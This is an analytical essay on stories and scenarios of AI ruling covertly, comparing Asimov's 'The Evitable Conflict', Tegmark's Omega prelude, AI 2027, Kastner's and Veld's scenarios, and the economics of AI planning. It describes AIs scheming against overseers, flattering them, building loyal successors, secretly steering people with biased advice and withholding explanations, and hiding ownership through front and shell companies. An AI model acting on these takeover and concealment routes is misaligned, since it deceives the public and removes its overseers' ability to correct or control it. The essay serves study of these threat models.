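# Stories of AI Ruling Quietly Through Companies, Media and Politics

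## The stories and the questions they share

A covert-rule story is a work of fiction or speculation in which an artificial intelligence, or a few people using one, comes to make the world's important decisions while the public still believes that presidents, parliaments and company boards make them. Isaac Asimov published the best-known early example in 1950, and AI researchers were still writing new ones in 2025 and 2026.

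The more familiar story about dangerous machines is the revolt. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear arsenal, and the computer uses the missiles to dictate terms to mankind. Everyone knows it is in charge, and people obey because the threat is plain. In a covert-rule story, the AI makes no open threat. Officials stay in office, companies still belong to their owners on paper, and elections take place on schedule, so hardly anyone notices the AI's rule or resists it.

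Covert rule also differs from drift, in which AI gains power without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, as machines take over the labour and thinking that used to give voters and consumers their leverage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined something similar, in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025). A covert-rule story adds a ruler with aims and a reason to conceal them, so it needs more evidence.

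### The three main works

The oldest story, "The Evitable Conflict", is the last in Asimov's 1950 collection *I, Robot*. Four giant computers, the Machines, plan production for the whole Earth, and human Co-ordinators carry out the plans. When small errors appear (surplus steel, a canal two months late), the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines made the errors on purpose, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. She says the Machines now steer humanity towards a good that humans cannot judge.

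MIT professor Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a prelude, "The Tale of the Omega Team", which Nautilus also published as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas, a secretive group inside an AI company, build a machine called Prometheus, which redesigns itself over a weekend until it can outearn any human. They keep it off the internet and use its output to make money, buy industries and news channels through intermediaries, and get their chosen politicians elected. In the end, an alliance of companies they control does most of what governments used to do.

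*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month and offers two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI that the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, Agent-5, which becomes the trusted adviser of the company and the US government and later strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AI that grows out of this bargain kills nearly all humans with biological weapons, ending about two and a half years of covert rule.

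Asimov wrote to entertain, so a reader can hardly fault him for giving his characters the premise that the Machines never err. Tegmark wrote his tale as a thought experiment, and he follows it by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen and whether they would want it to. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, he returns to the subject in chapter 4.

The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Five people wrote it, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they scrapped a finished draft and started over. It also warns that neither of its endings is a recommendation. Because the scenario is meant as a prediction, events can confirm or refute each of its dated steps, which is not true of Asimov's stories.

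The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for the arrival of human-level general AI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it even odds) were somewhat later. In 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. His group's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

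### Terms

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *AI 2027* extends this to every cognitive task, and the AIs in its race ending reach that level in December 2027. Asimov's Machines never reach it. They are far better than any human at collecting and relating data, but one of Byerley's deputies points out that they cannot replace the buyers who grade cotton by touch, because nobody knows exactly what those buyers are sensing. Superintelligence is therefore not part of the definition of covert rule. A narrower system might be enough if it controlled something important enough, as Asimov's Machines control the economy.

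An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in ability when AI systems design better AI systems. The British mathematician Irving Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and human ability would fall far behind. Tegmark's Omegas act on this argument.

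Good's argument leaves the pace open. If each improvement were much harder to find than the one before, the explosion would fizzle. The stories choose very different speeds:

- Prometheus starts up at nine on a Friday morning, finishes its first redesign by ten and reaches version 5.0 by two in the afternoon.
- In *AI 2027* the climb from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence lasts from March to December 2027, because even tireless AI researchers must wait for computing power to run their experiments.
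- Asimov has a slow ancestor of the same idea. Mathematicians spend years calculating one artificial brain, use it to calculate a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps, after which no human can check the result.

Speed matters to the plots because a fast explosion gives its owner a long lead before anyone outside has noticed.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. It need not be hostile. Agent-3, an earlier model in *AI 2027*, tells its overseers whatever looks good to them but does not work against them, whereas Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to achieve them. Asimov's Machines are a debatable case. Their makers built them never to harm a human being. Calvin infers that they have widened this rule, without being asked, to cover humanity as a whole, which lets them put a few people out of work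 for the sake of everyone else.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. It could be a machine or a world parliament with enough power, and it could exist without people knowing about it. The Omegas become a singleton, and so does Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs in the race ending. Asimov has four Machines, but each works from the others' results, and Calvin treats them as having one purpose.

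Nominal authority is the formal right to decide, kept by people or bodies that no longer determine the outcome. One test is whether the outcome would change if the official decided otherwise. If it would, the authority is real, even if the official rarely uses it. By this test, the US government in the race ending still has real authority in December 2027, when humans could probably have switched Agent-5 off, but has lost it by 2029, when leaders lead only in appearance. The test is hard to apply because an official who freely takes good advice every time looks the same as one who has no choice.

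### Rule by an AI and rule by people using one

An AI takes over in two of the three works, Asimov's and the race ending of *AI 2027*. In the *Life 3.0* prelude, a human team rules through an AI that it keeps locked up.

The Omegas go to great lengths to keep Prometheus contained. The main Prometheus engine has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to one computer that the team controls. When they run its code on rented servers, they seal it inside a simulated computer nicknamed Pandora's Box and wipe the memory after each task. They give up a plan to earn $10 billion from computer games because they cannot seal a game this way, and later they refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly.

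Even so, the Omegas may have less control than they appear to. Prometheus writes the growth plan, selects the politicians and recommends whom to bribe, and in the Nautilus text the Omegas regard it as "the perfect oracle". Because it is confined, Prometheus cannot act on its own, but it still chooses what to recommend. If the Omegas approve every proposal and cannot check its advice, they are in much the same position as Asimov's Co-ordinators. Tegmark leaves open whether they have reached that point.

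*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) works through the human version in more technical detail. OpenBrain's chief executive orders an AI to give the company's models a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve him while they appear to serve everyone. He ends up ruling from behind a president who keeps the title. The plot assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. Since the chief executive can't check either, Kastner accepts that a man ruling through a loyal AI would look basically the same from outside as an AI exploiting a man it will later discard.

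The difference still matters, because the two outcomes depend on opposite turns in AI research. Rule by a misaligned AI becomes more likely if developers fail to control what their systems want. Rule by a few people becomes more likely if they succeed, since an AI that reliably obeys can obey one person. (Asimov's Machines fit neither description well. They take over because they follow their basic rule so thoroughly.)

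The remedies differ too. Kastner thinks a government could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to them considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment, mainly through tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at the company. Members of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind both *AI 2027* and Kastner's scenario, guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20% if no AI takes over first. Kastner presents the plot as one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely.

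### Eight works compared

The comparison also includes four other works. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a computer helps a lunar colony rebel. Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas* is about a famous newsman who secretly controls the events he reports. The television series *Person of Interest* sets two surveillance AIs against each other in present-day New York. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (Veld, 2026) retells the *AI 2027* story. The main changes are that OpenBrain has close competitors and Agent-4 fights back when the government shuts it down.

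| Work | Year | Whose goals are served | Main channel of influence | Who knows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | 1950 | Humanity's, as the Machines judge them | Economic plans that officials follow | Calvin, by inference, and Byerley | The Machines stay in control, with Calvin's approval |
| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | 1966 | The lunar rebels' | The colony's computer and telephone systems; an invented human leader | The founders of the conspiracy | The Moon wins independence and the computer falls silent |
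| Budrys, *Michaelmas* | 1977 | The newsman's | News reporting and access to computer networks | The newsman and his AI, Domino | He defeats a rival scheme and keeps his hidden role |
| *Person of Interest* | 2011–2016 | Those of Samaritan, one of the two AIs | Surveillance and human agents | Samaritan's operators, some officials and a small resistance | A virus destroys Samaritan; the other AI survives |
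| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* prelude | 2017 | The Omega team's | Companies, news channels and elections | The Omegas | They run the planet; their further plan stays unstated |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2025 | Those of misaligned AIs | Advice to executives and officials | The AIs; a few humans suspect | The AI kills nearly all humans |
| Kastner | 2025 | One chief executive's | Secretly loyal AI in government and social media | The chief executive; later, by degrees, the public | He governs behind a powerless president |
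| Veld | 2026 | Those of two misaligned AIs, and of the US and its allies through a third | Advice to rival governments and a hold on their weapons | The AIs and the highest US officials | Humans keep a quarter of space |

Human goals prevail in four of the eight works, so machines that rule for their own ends are less typical of the genre than their reputation suggests. The works also differ in what the public doesn't know. Asimov's public knows about the Machines and willingly follows their plans, but doesn't know that the Machines have begun to choose the goals. People in the race ending talk to Agent-5 every day without knowing its goals. The Omegas have the much harder task of hiding that Prometheus exists.

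### What would have to be true

These stories depend on seven assumptions. Each story relies on some of them more than others, so if one assumption were false, it would undermine some stories but not others.

1. The AI can plan well enough. Asimov's Machines must foresee how a whole economy will respond to their advice, including how far each executive will disobey it.
2. It can earn money and own businesses without anyone tracing them. The *Life 3.0* prelude depends on this from the first weekend. The race ending barely does, since Agent-5 works inside a company that is already rich.
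3. It can persuade the public. The Omegas' news channels move whole electorates, and Kastner's Agent-5 adjusts which stories social media sites promote. Asimov's Machines run no campaigns at all.
4. Officials come to trust it, to the point where they stop looking for a second opinion or can no longer find one that is independent.
5. It can find human faces. Somebody has to stand for election, sign the law and shake the foreign leader's hand, and that person must either not know who is in control or not mind.
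6. It can settle with rivals. A competing AI of similar ability could expose a hidden ruler or fight it. Tegmark avoids the problem by giving the Omegas a lead that nobody else approaches, while the AIs in the race ending and in Veld's scenario have to bargain.
7. It can stay hidden for long enough. The Omegas need years of false names and cover stories. Agent-5 gets by with less, because the people who suspect it have only circumstantial evidence and the public remembers earlier warnings that came to nothing.

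## Steering an economy by advice: Asimov's Machines

Asimov's Machines depend on planning more than any other AI in these stories, because they can do almost nothing else. They answer questions about production and employment, and people act on the answers. The Machines own no companies, run no news channels and command no police. "The Evitable Conflict" is therefore a good story for examining whether an AI could plan well enough to rule.

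### Four small failures

The story takes place in 2052. Earth has four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern), each with its own Machine and a human Vice-Co-ordinator. A Machine takes in data from its Region and recommends what to produce, where to put factories and how many workers a project needs. It cannot enforce its advice, but people follow it because it has worked. According to Byerley, unemployment and shortages have vanished, and who owns a factory hardly matters any more because any owner would run it as the Machine directs.

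Byerley has noticed four failures. World Steel has a surplus of 20,000 long tons, the canal in Mexico is late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin has been laying men off. None of them does much damage. But Vincent Silver, research director at the company that makes the Machines, insists that such errors cannot happen, though he admits that no human could check. The two men gave the Machine the original data for the steel decision, its own answer and what actually followed, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

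Byerley then visits the Vice-Co-ordinators, who all play down the problem. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin cheerfully calls his job a sinecure. He blames the lay-offs on the difficulty of growing two thousand strains of yeast for a public whose tastes keep changing. Waste has risen about a hundredfold since the Machine's first years, but it is still just under a tenth of one percent of turnover. He also mentions Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed after a more efficient competitor opened in the same city. The Machine had approved the new plant but, oddly, had never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge.

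In the Tropic Region, Lincoln Ngoma traces the canal's delay to a cave-in. The engineer, Francisco Villafranca, had used a figure that ignored the effect of heavy rain. When officials reran his data on the Machine, it gave a different answer. Villafranca swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had changed. The officials offered him a lower post, and he quit.

Madame Szegeczowska, in Geneva, suspects that the Northern company running the Almaden mines never consulted its Machine, and is pleased that the owners are selling out to Spaniards. Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, assures Byerley that nobody could feed a Machine false data, because it compares each new figure with everything else it holds. It would reject, for example, an average July temperature of 57°F for Iowa.

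Byerley finds that the failures are linked by the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking orders from a machine. Its members include Villafranca, Vrasayana, five directors of World Steel and at least one man at the mining company. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it. He plans to ban the Society and to make anyone seeking an executive or technical post swear that they don't belong to it.

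### Correcting for disobedience

Calvin tells him that the ban will fail, because nobody can disobey a Machine to any effect. She describes what engineers would call a control loop:

1. The Machine receives data on the economy, including what each executive did with its earlier advice.
2. It works out the result it wants.
3. It estimates how far, and in which direction, this executive will depart from what it tells him.
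4. It shifts its recommendation by enough to cancel the expected departure.
5. The executive disobeys as predicted, the result comes out as intended, and his behaviour becomes data for the next round.

Suppose a Machine needs 100,000 tons of steel from a director who always makes 10% more than he is told to. It tells him to make about 90,900 tons, so he makes 100,000 and believes he has defied it.

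If the loop works, sabotage cannot explain the surplus. Calvin and Byerley have already agreed that the Machines do not err or accept false data, which leaves the possibility that the Machines created the surplus deliberately. They can use the same loop to aim 20,000 tons too high as easily as to reach the right figure, and the directors will take the blame.

Calvin calls this a guess, and there is little evidence for it. The Society's members would turn up around the failures whether they were saboteurs or targets. Only Villafranca's complaint favours her theory over Byerley's, and it has a more innocent explanation. The Machine may have predicted that he would disobey and adjusted its answer to compensate, but he then did as he was told. Nor does anyone connect Vrasayana, who made iodine, or any other Society member to the Tientsin lay-offs, one of the failures that first worried Byerley.

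Engineers now build simple versions of this loop. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who sometimes takes an algorithm's advice and otherwise falls back on habit:

actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

The adherence level, θ, runs from 0 (the person ignores all advice) to 1 (the person always follows it). Most software recommends whatever would be best at θ = 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the advice that gives the best result once it is mixed with the person's habits, and show that an efficient algorithm can find it. They also prove that if a plan assumes full obedience, even rare departures from it can leave people far worse off than if they had kept to their habits, much as half of a two-part treatment can be worse than none.

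Alibaba's warehouses provide a working example. Software there tells packers which box to use. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Sun and colleagues changed the advice for orders where the packer was more likely than not to overrule it. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Calvin goes further and claims that the correction brings the result all the way back to the optimum. That is possible with a director who always adds a tenth, because his output still depends on the Machine's advice, but not in general with one who ignores the advice half the time and does what he has always done. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the best attainable result can only improve as θ rises, and at θ = 0 the advice makes no difference.

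The Machine also has to learn how each person disobeys. The method in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) estimates θ while giving advice. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) is more general and allows for any pattern of response. A driver told to brake gently might brake hard, coast or speed up, each with its own probability. In simulations of one car following another, with invented driver responses, the paper's algorithm outperformed advice that ignored disobedience.

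Ma and colleagues assume, however, that people's pattern of disobedience stays the same while the records accumulate. A Society member who learned that the Machine was adjusting his instructions could start obeying only on some days, and the old records would no longer predict his behavior. The Machines therefore have a practical reason, which Calvin does not mention, to keep quiet about the loop.

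### From a human being to humanity

Calvin's explanation of why the Machines would do this starts with the First Law of Robotics, which she thinks they have widened. Because they work for everyone at once, they replace "a human being" with "humanity": "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm."

She then argues that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake, by moving their enemies out of positions where they could do damage. The penalties are mild because individuals still count. Vrasayana ends up as an engineer in the plant that outcompeted his, with less pay and responsibility.

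The wider law is much harder to apply than the original. Judging whether a policy harms humanity requires forecasts and a view of what makes a good life, while whether a falling beam will hit someone is mostly a question of fact. Calvin accepts this, saying that the best future might be pastoral, entirely urban, a caste society or anarchy, and that only the Machines know which. Under the wider law, anyone who thinks the Machines are bad for people and has the power to act on that belief also becomes, by the Machines' own reasoning, a danger to humanity. The Machines can reach this conclusion without any selfish wish to survive, as long as they consider their work indispensable.

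The Machines' silence follows from the same law. Silver thought the Machine might be unable to discuss data implying that it could harm a human being. Calvin thinks it had an explanation and withheld it out of kindness, because people would be unhappy, and hurt in their pride, to learn that the Machines were directing their future. If she is right, Byerley can never check her theory by asking a Machine, since it would deny the theory for the same reason.

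### The calculation debate

All of this assumes that a machine could plan a world economy. When Asimov wrote, economists had been arguing for thirty years about whether anyone could. *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts that the Viennese economist Otto Neurath argued after the First World War that wartime controls had shown central planning to be feasible, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that central planning could not be done rationally. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells machinery and raw materials, so these have no market prices. Without prices, planners cannot tell whether copper pipes or lead pipes would be more wasteful.

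Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them where shortages appeared and cutting them where goods piled up. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, change from day to day, and often exist only as skills or hunches that their owners cannot put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, summarize this as the epistemic claim that no central body could ever learn everything it would need to know.

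Hayek's argument is the harder one to answer with the Machines. They have all the calculating power Lange's board could need, but they cannot replace the cotton buyers, who have exactly the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind.

Modern work in the Austrian tradition of Mises and Hayek does not entirely rule out the Machines either. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) treats planning as the problem of deciding, for any economy and any policy goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. It concludes that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. A footnote adds that this does not rule out a planner with full insight into everyone's values and the future. The result also concerns all possible economies, so a procedure might still work for one particular economy.

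### The cost of the best plan

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, gave planners a method in 1939. Linear programming starts from a list of available resources, a list of production processes with their inputs and outputs, and a value for each product. It then finds the mix of processes with the highest total value. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies Kantorovich's work to an economy with no human workers. In this model, no small change can improve a plan exactly when there is a set of internal prices, called shadow prices, at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. A perfect plan and an idealised market would thus arrive at the same place. (Byerley says something similar about Adam Smith and Karl Marx.)

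The trouble is the amount of computation. Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay prompted by Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, worked out how it grows. With *n* quantities to decide, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of goods, *n*, the computation required grows as *n* to the power 3.5. Ten times as many goods then require about 3,160 times as much computation.

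The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi supposed, generously, that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, the problem becomes a thousand times larger and takes about 30 billion times as long to solve, or roughly a thousand years. Publishing optimal prices and letting firms do the rest would not help, because finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan.

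Two other calculations need much less computation. Rob Axtell showed that in a market without a central plan, traders bargaining in pairs can approach equilibrium prices with computation that grows as *n*², although the outcome depends on who trades with whom first. Paul Cockshott, who thinks computers can make socialism work, relies on a calculation whose computation grows only in proportion to *n*, as long as each product has few direct inputs. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, objects that Cockshott's calculation only adds up the resources for a plan after somebody has chosen what to make and which techniques to use.

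| Increase in number of goods | Finding the best plan | Bargaining in pairs | Adding up a chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 3,160 times the work | 100 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 million times | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | about 30 billion times | 1 million times | 1,000 times |

The thousand-year figure is out of date, because a large data centre in 2026 can do far more than a thousand times the arithmetic of a 2012 desktop. For a problem of this size, dividing the work among processors is now a bigger obstacle than the amount of arithmetic. Shalizi points out that adding processors easily speeds up such a problem only if it breaks into nearly separate blocks, and an economy probably doesn't, since every industry draws on the same labour. A better algorithm could also lower the exponent, since 3.5 comes from the best guarantee available in 2012.

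Accepting a rougher plan saves surprisingly little work. The formula uses the logarithm of the error, so relaxing the tolerance from one part in a million to one in a thousand only halves the work.

Fixed costs cause a different difficulty because linear programming cannot represent them. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, needs a crew and fuel however empty it is. No general method finds the best plan efficiently once such costs are included. Ching says that one of his Machine's chief tasks is deciding where to put factories, which is a problem of this kind. Firms routinely solve it tolerably well, but they don't get waste down to a thousandth of one percent.

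Asimov's Machines run the economy almost perfectly, but an AI could rule covertly with much less skill. People would go on taking its advice if it were reliably somewhat better than their own judgement.

Recent simulations are weak evidence on whether a central planner would outperform a market. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a simulated planner beat a simulated market in all fifteen invented economies, with an average welfare loss of about 0.10 against 0.31. But as the paper explains, the planner used a table of which industries supply which, while the market's firms did not, and about 40% of sectors in a typical run had no firm at all. The planner also had only to add up inputs, which is the easy problem, for an economy of just 150 sectors.

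### Knowledge and aims

Computing power cannot process knowledge that nobody has recorded, but AI has changed what it takes to record it. Mackenzie says there is nothing to feed the Machine, because the cotton buyers cannot explain their judgement. A modern learning system could learn to grade cotton without their explanation, given enough samples graded by experts and sensors that can detect what the buyers feel. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is turning a growing share of such know-how into data that a head office can copy and use.

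They express the consequences in a model of a company with *N* branches, of which headquarters can process *K*. Coordination multiplies the value of a branch manager's efforts by λ, and α is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. If the branches are alike and their knowledge can travel, central control is sure to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With a hundred branches and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process only ten of them needs coordination to multiply value twelvefold before this condition holds, while one that can process all hundred needs a multiplier of only about 1.2. AI raises *K*, so it favours the centre. Something like Ching's sinecure existed as early as the 1980s at the Mrs. Fields chain of cookie shops, where headquarters used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder,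 Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to execute the plan, not to make it.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge, and that AI could just as well make it available to the branches. A café owner with a good enough AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. The AI company Thinking Machines has sided with Hayek. In a passage that DBx (2026) quotes from *The Wall Street Journal*, the company argues that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not a lack of intelligence. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, takes a middle position, arguing that AI makes some kinds of planning considerably stronger but that Hayek's argument still holds.

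How much survives depends on the kind of knowledge. Skills like the cotton buyers' look vulnerable because they leave examples to learn from. Knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as how people will take to a product no one has thought of, is safer because nobody has data on it. In a market, people find out when someone tries selling the product.

People also lie to planners. Mackenzie's safeguard catches figures that clash with the rest of the data, such as a freezing July temperature for Iowa, but it would miss a factory that had understated its capacity by a tenth every year since it opened. Mackenzie thinks people can't lie that consistently. Soviet managers had good reason to understate their capacity, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for such lies.

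Disagreement about aims is a separate problem, because more information does not settle it. Before a linear program can run, someone has to decide how many towels are worth one coat. McAllester takes these relative values from market prices, so that people vote with their purchases. This gives the rich more votes, McAllester concedes, but an equal basic income is suggested as a way to make prices a fairer guide. Shalizi doubts that any committee, electorate or dictator could state real preferences over millions of goods. Voters could choose between summaries, but whoever filled in the details would be making value judgements for them.

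"Do not harm humanity" doesn't specify how much weight to give different harms, so the Machines have to decide, and most of their power lies in that choice. Szegeczowska partly recognizes this. Her Machine advises whatever is best for Europe, which turns out to be dependence on the North. She cannot tell whether that advice rests on a finding about economics or on the Machine's decision about how Europeans should live.

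### Steering with a few errors

The Machines can act against the Society for Humanity without a complete plan. The Machine ruined Vrasayana by approving one factory and withholding one warning. On Calvin's theory, it removed Villafranca by giving one wrong answer about rain. Each move required knowledge of only one man and one business. The Machines can't dismiss anyone, but they don't need to, because employers already punish failure and believe the Machine over the engineer.

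Shalizi draws the same distinction, arguing that the obstacles to optimal planning are a matter of scale, not principle, and do not apply to someone who only intervenes in existing markets or firms. A central bank, for example, sets a few prices and leaves millions of others alone.

Advice can shift a market in this way too, even without a plan for the whole market. The American company RealPage recommended rents to many large landlords using their competitors' data. The US Department of Justice alleged in 2024 that this let the landlords raise rents together without talking to one another.

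Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested the idea on 129 people who played firms in three-firm markets. In each of 25 rounds, each player chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price. In theory, competing firms would each make 24.75 units, while firms in a cartel would each make 16.5 and earn a third more. Some players received advice that the experimenters had secretly lowered by 8.25 units, the difference between the two. These players kept producing less than the competitive amount and made higher profits, at the expense of the imaginary customers.

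That is steering by biased advice, and nobody in the market knew about the bias. But the advice made its recipients richer, so they had reason to keep following it. Vrasayana and Villafranca, by contrast, lost by trusting theirs. An adviser can ruin its clients only while each failure looks like the client's own fault.

An ordinary economy would make that easier in one respect. Byerley notices a surplus of 20,000 tons of steel only because the Machines have almost abolished waste, and nobody in a real steel industry would think it unusual. But costs and prices in an ordinary economy also move for many reasons at once, which would make the Machines' interventions less precise. A small change meant to unseat one director might leave him in place or bankrupt his suppliers.

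Calvin's Machines must do no more damage than necessary, so before they delay a canal they have to work out how the delay will affect everyone who was counting on it. Those effects extend across the whole economy, so the Machines still need full planning to limit the harm they do. An AI that did not have to limit side effects could skip this calculation.

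## Earning money and hiding ownership behind companies

Asimov's Machines never need money, because every factory already follows their advice. The Omegas in the *Life 3.0* prelude start with no customers and have to keep their AI secret. They build four kinds of business in turn, and each one pays for the next.

### Doubling money every eight hours

The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay strangers small sums for short tasks such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture. In the text that Nautilus printed, Prometheus can do about half of the site's task categories acceptably by Friday night. It writes a small program for each of these categories, and the Omegas run the programs on computers they rent from Amazon. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the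 money on more computers.

Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day. Each hour it is multiplied by the eighth root of 2, or about 1.09, which matches the 9% an hour that Tegmark gives.

By Sunday the Omegas are making $1 million a day. Their money grows eightfold each day, so if they have *S* on Friday night, they have 8*S* on Saturday night and 64*S* on Sunday night. Sunday's profit is the difference between the last two, 56*S*, so *S* is about $18,000, which a few colleagues could put on their credit cards. At the same rate they would have about $2.4 trillion a week later, but they find that they cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

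The real limit is probably much lower. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated that more than 2,000 people were active on the site at any given time. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara and colleagues, 2018) found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Two thousand people earning $2 an hour around the clock make $96,000 a day. Only 4% of the workers in Hara's study earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, but even if everyone earned that much, the total would be about $350,000. These figures are rough, and the number of workers is a minimum, but the Omegas appear to earn several times what the whole site paid out while working in half of its task categories.

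Tegmark could fix this by choosing a bigger market, such as the freelancing site Upwork, where clients spend about $4 billion a year, or $11 million a day. But Upwork's clients often want to interview the people they hire, and Mechanical Turk suits the Omegas because its customers don't ask for interviews.

Tegmark's assumption that customers would not notice the machine is better supported. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

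The false names are harder to arrange than the work, since every account needs a way to receive money. The nearest real case involves North Korean programmers who took remote jobs at American companies. According to the US Department of Justice, an Arizona woman named Christina Chapman helped them get work at 309 companies using 68 stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home so the workers seemed to be in the United States. A court sent her to prison in 2025. The scheme brought in about $17 million over roughly three years, which shows that people can earn money under false names on a large scale, but it averaged only about $15,500 a day and needed an accomplice with a real address.

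### A film studio with imaginary suppliers

The Omegas spend most of Sunday's profit on the computing for an animated film. They choose animation because nobody will ask who the actors are. The following Friday they open a streaming site where the first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents each. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

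To earn $100 million a day at full price, the Omegas would have to sell more than 200 million episodes daily. Their annual revenue would be $36.5 billion, about three times Netflix's in 2017, when the book came out. With production costs close to zero, they could undercut everyone, but they would still have to find viewers. In Tegmark's story, they do this with heavy advertising, excellent reviews and a product that viewers find addictive.

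The site is a front company, a business whose visible owners and purpose hide who controls it and why. Its cover story is that it buys most of its programmes from independent studios in poor regions. The Omegas set up fake studios in places such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia, where few journalists will go. The only real employees there do marketing and administration, and they tell callers that the production team works somewhere else and isn't giving interviews. Later the Omegas hire real screenwriters, so that most people in the business assume colleagues in another country make the films.

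That might satisfy a journalist, but an accountant would be harder to fool. A company taking in $100 million a day has to show tax offices what it spent. If it pays the fake studios, large sums go to businesses with no animators, much as in an ordinary false-invoice fraud. If it doesn't pay them, its books show a film company that spends almost nothing on films. The prelude doesn't mention auditors or tax inspectors.

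### Data centres and inventions

Renting so much computing power would eventually raise questions, so the Omegas build their own data centres. The buildings belong to seemingly unconnected shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. The people who run the centres think they are managing an ordinary cloud-computing business whose sales team works remotely.

This is the most realistic of the four stages, because technology companies already do something like it. Google negotiated for a data centre in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka LLC, and residents learned that Google was involved only after officials had approved tax breaks. The Omegas have to hide their name from everyone, including governments, for years, while Google hid its name from neighbours and competitors for a few months.

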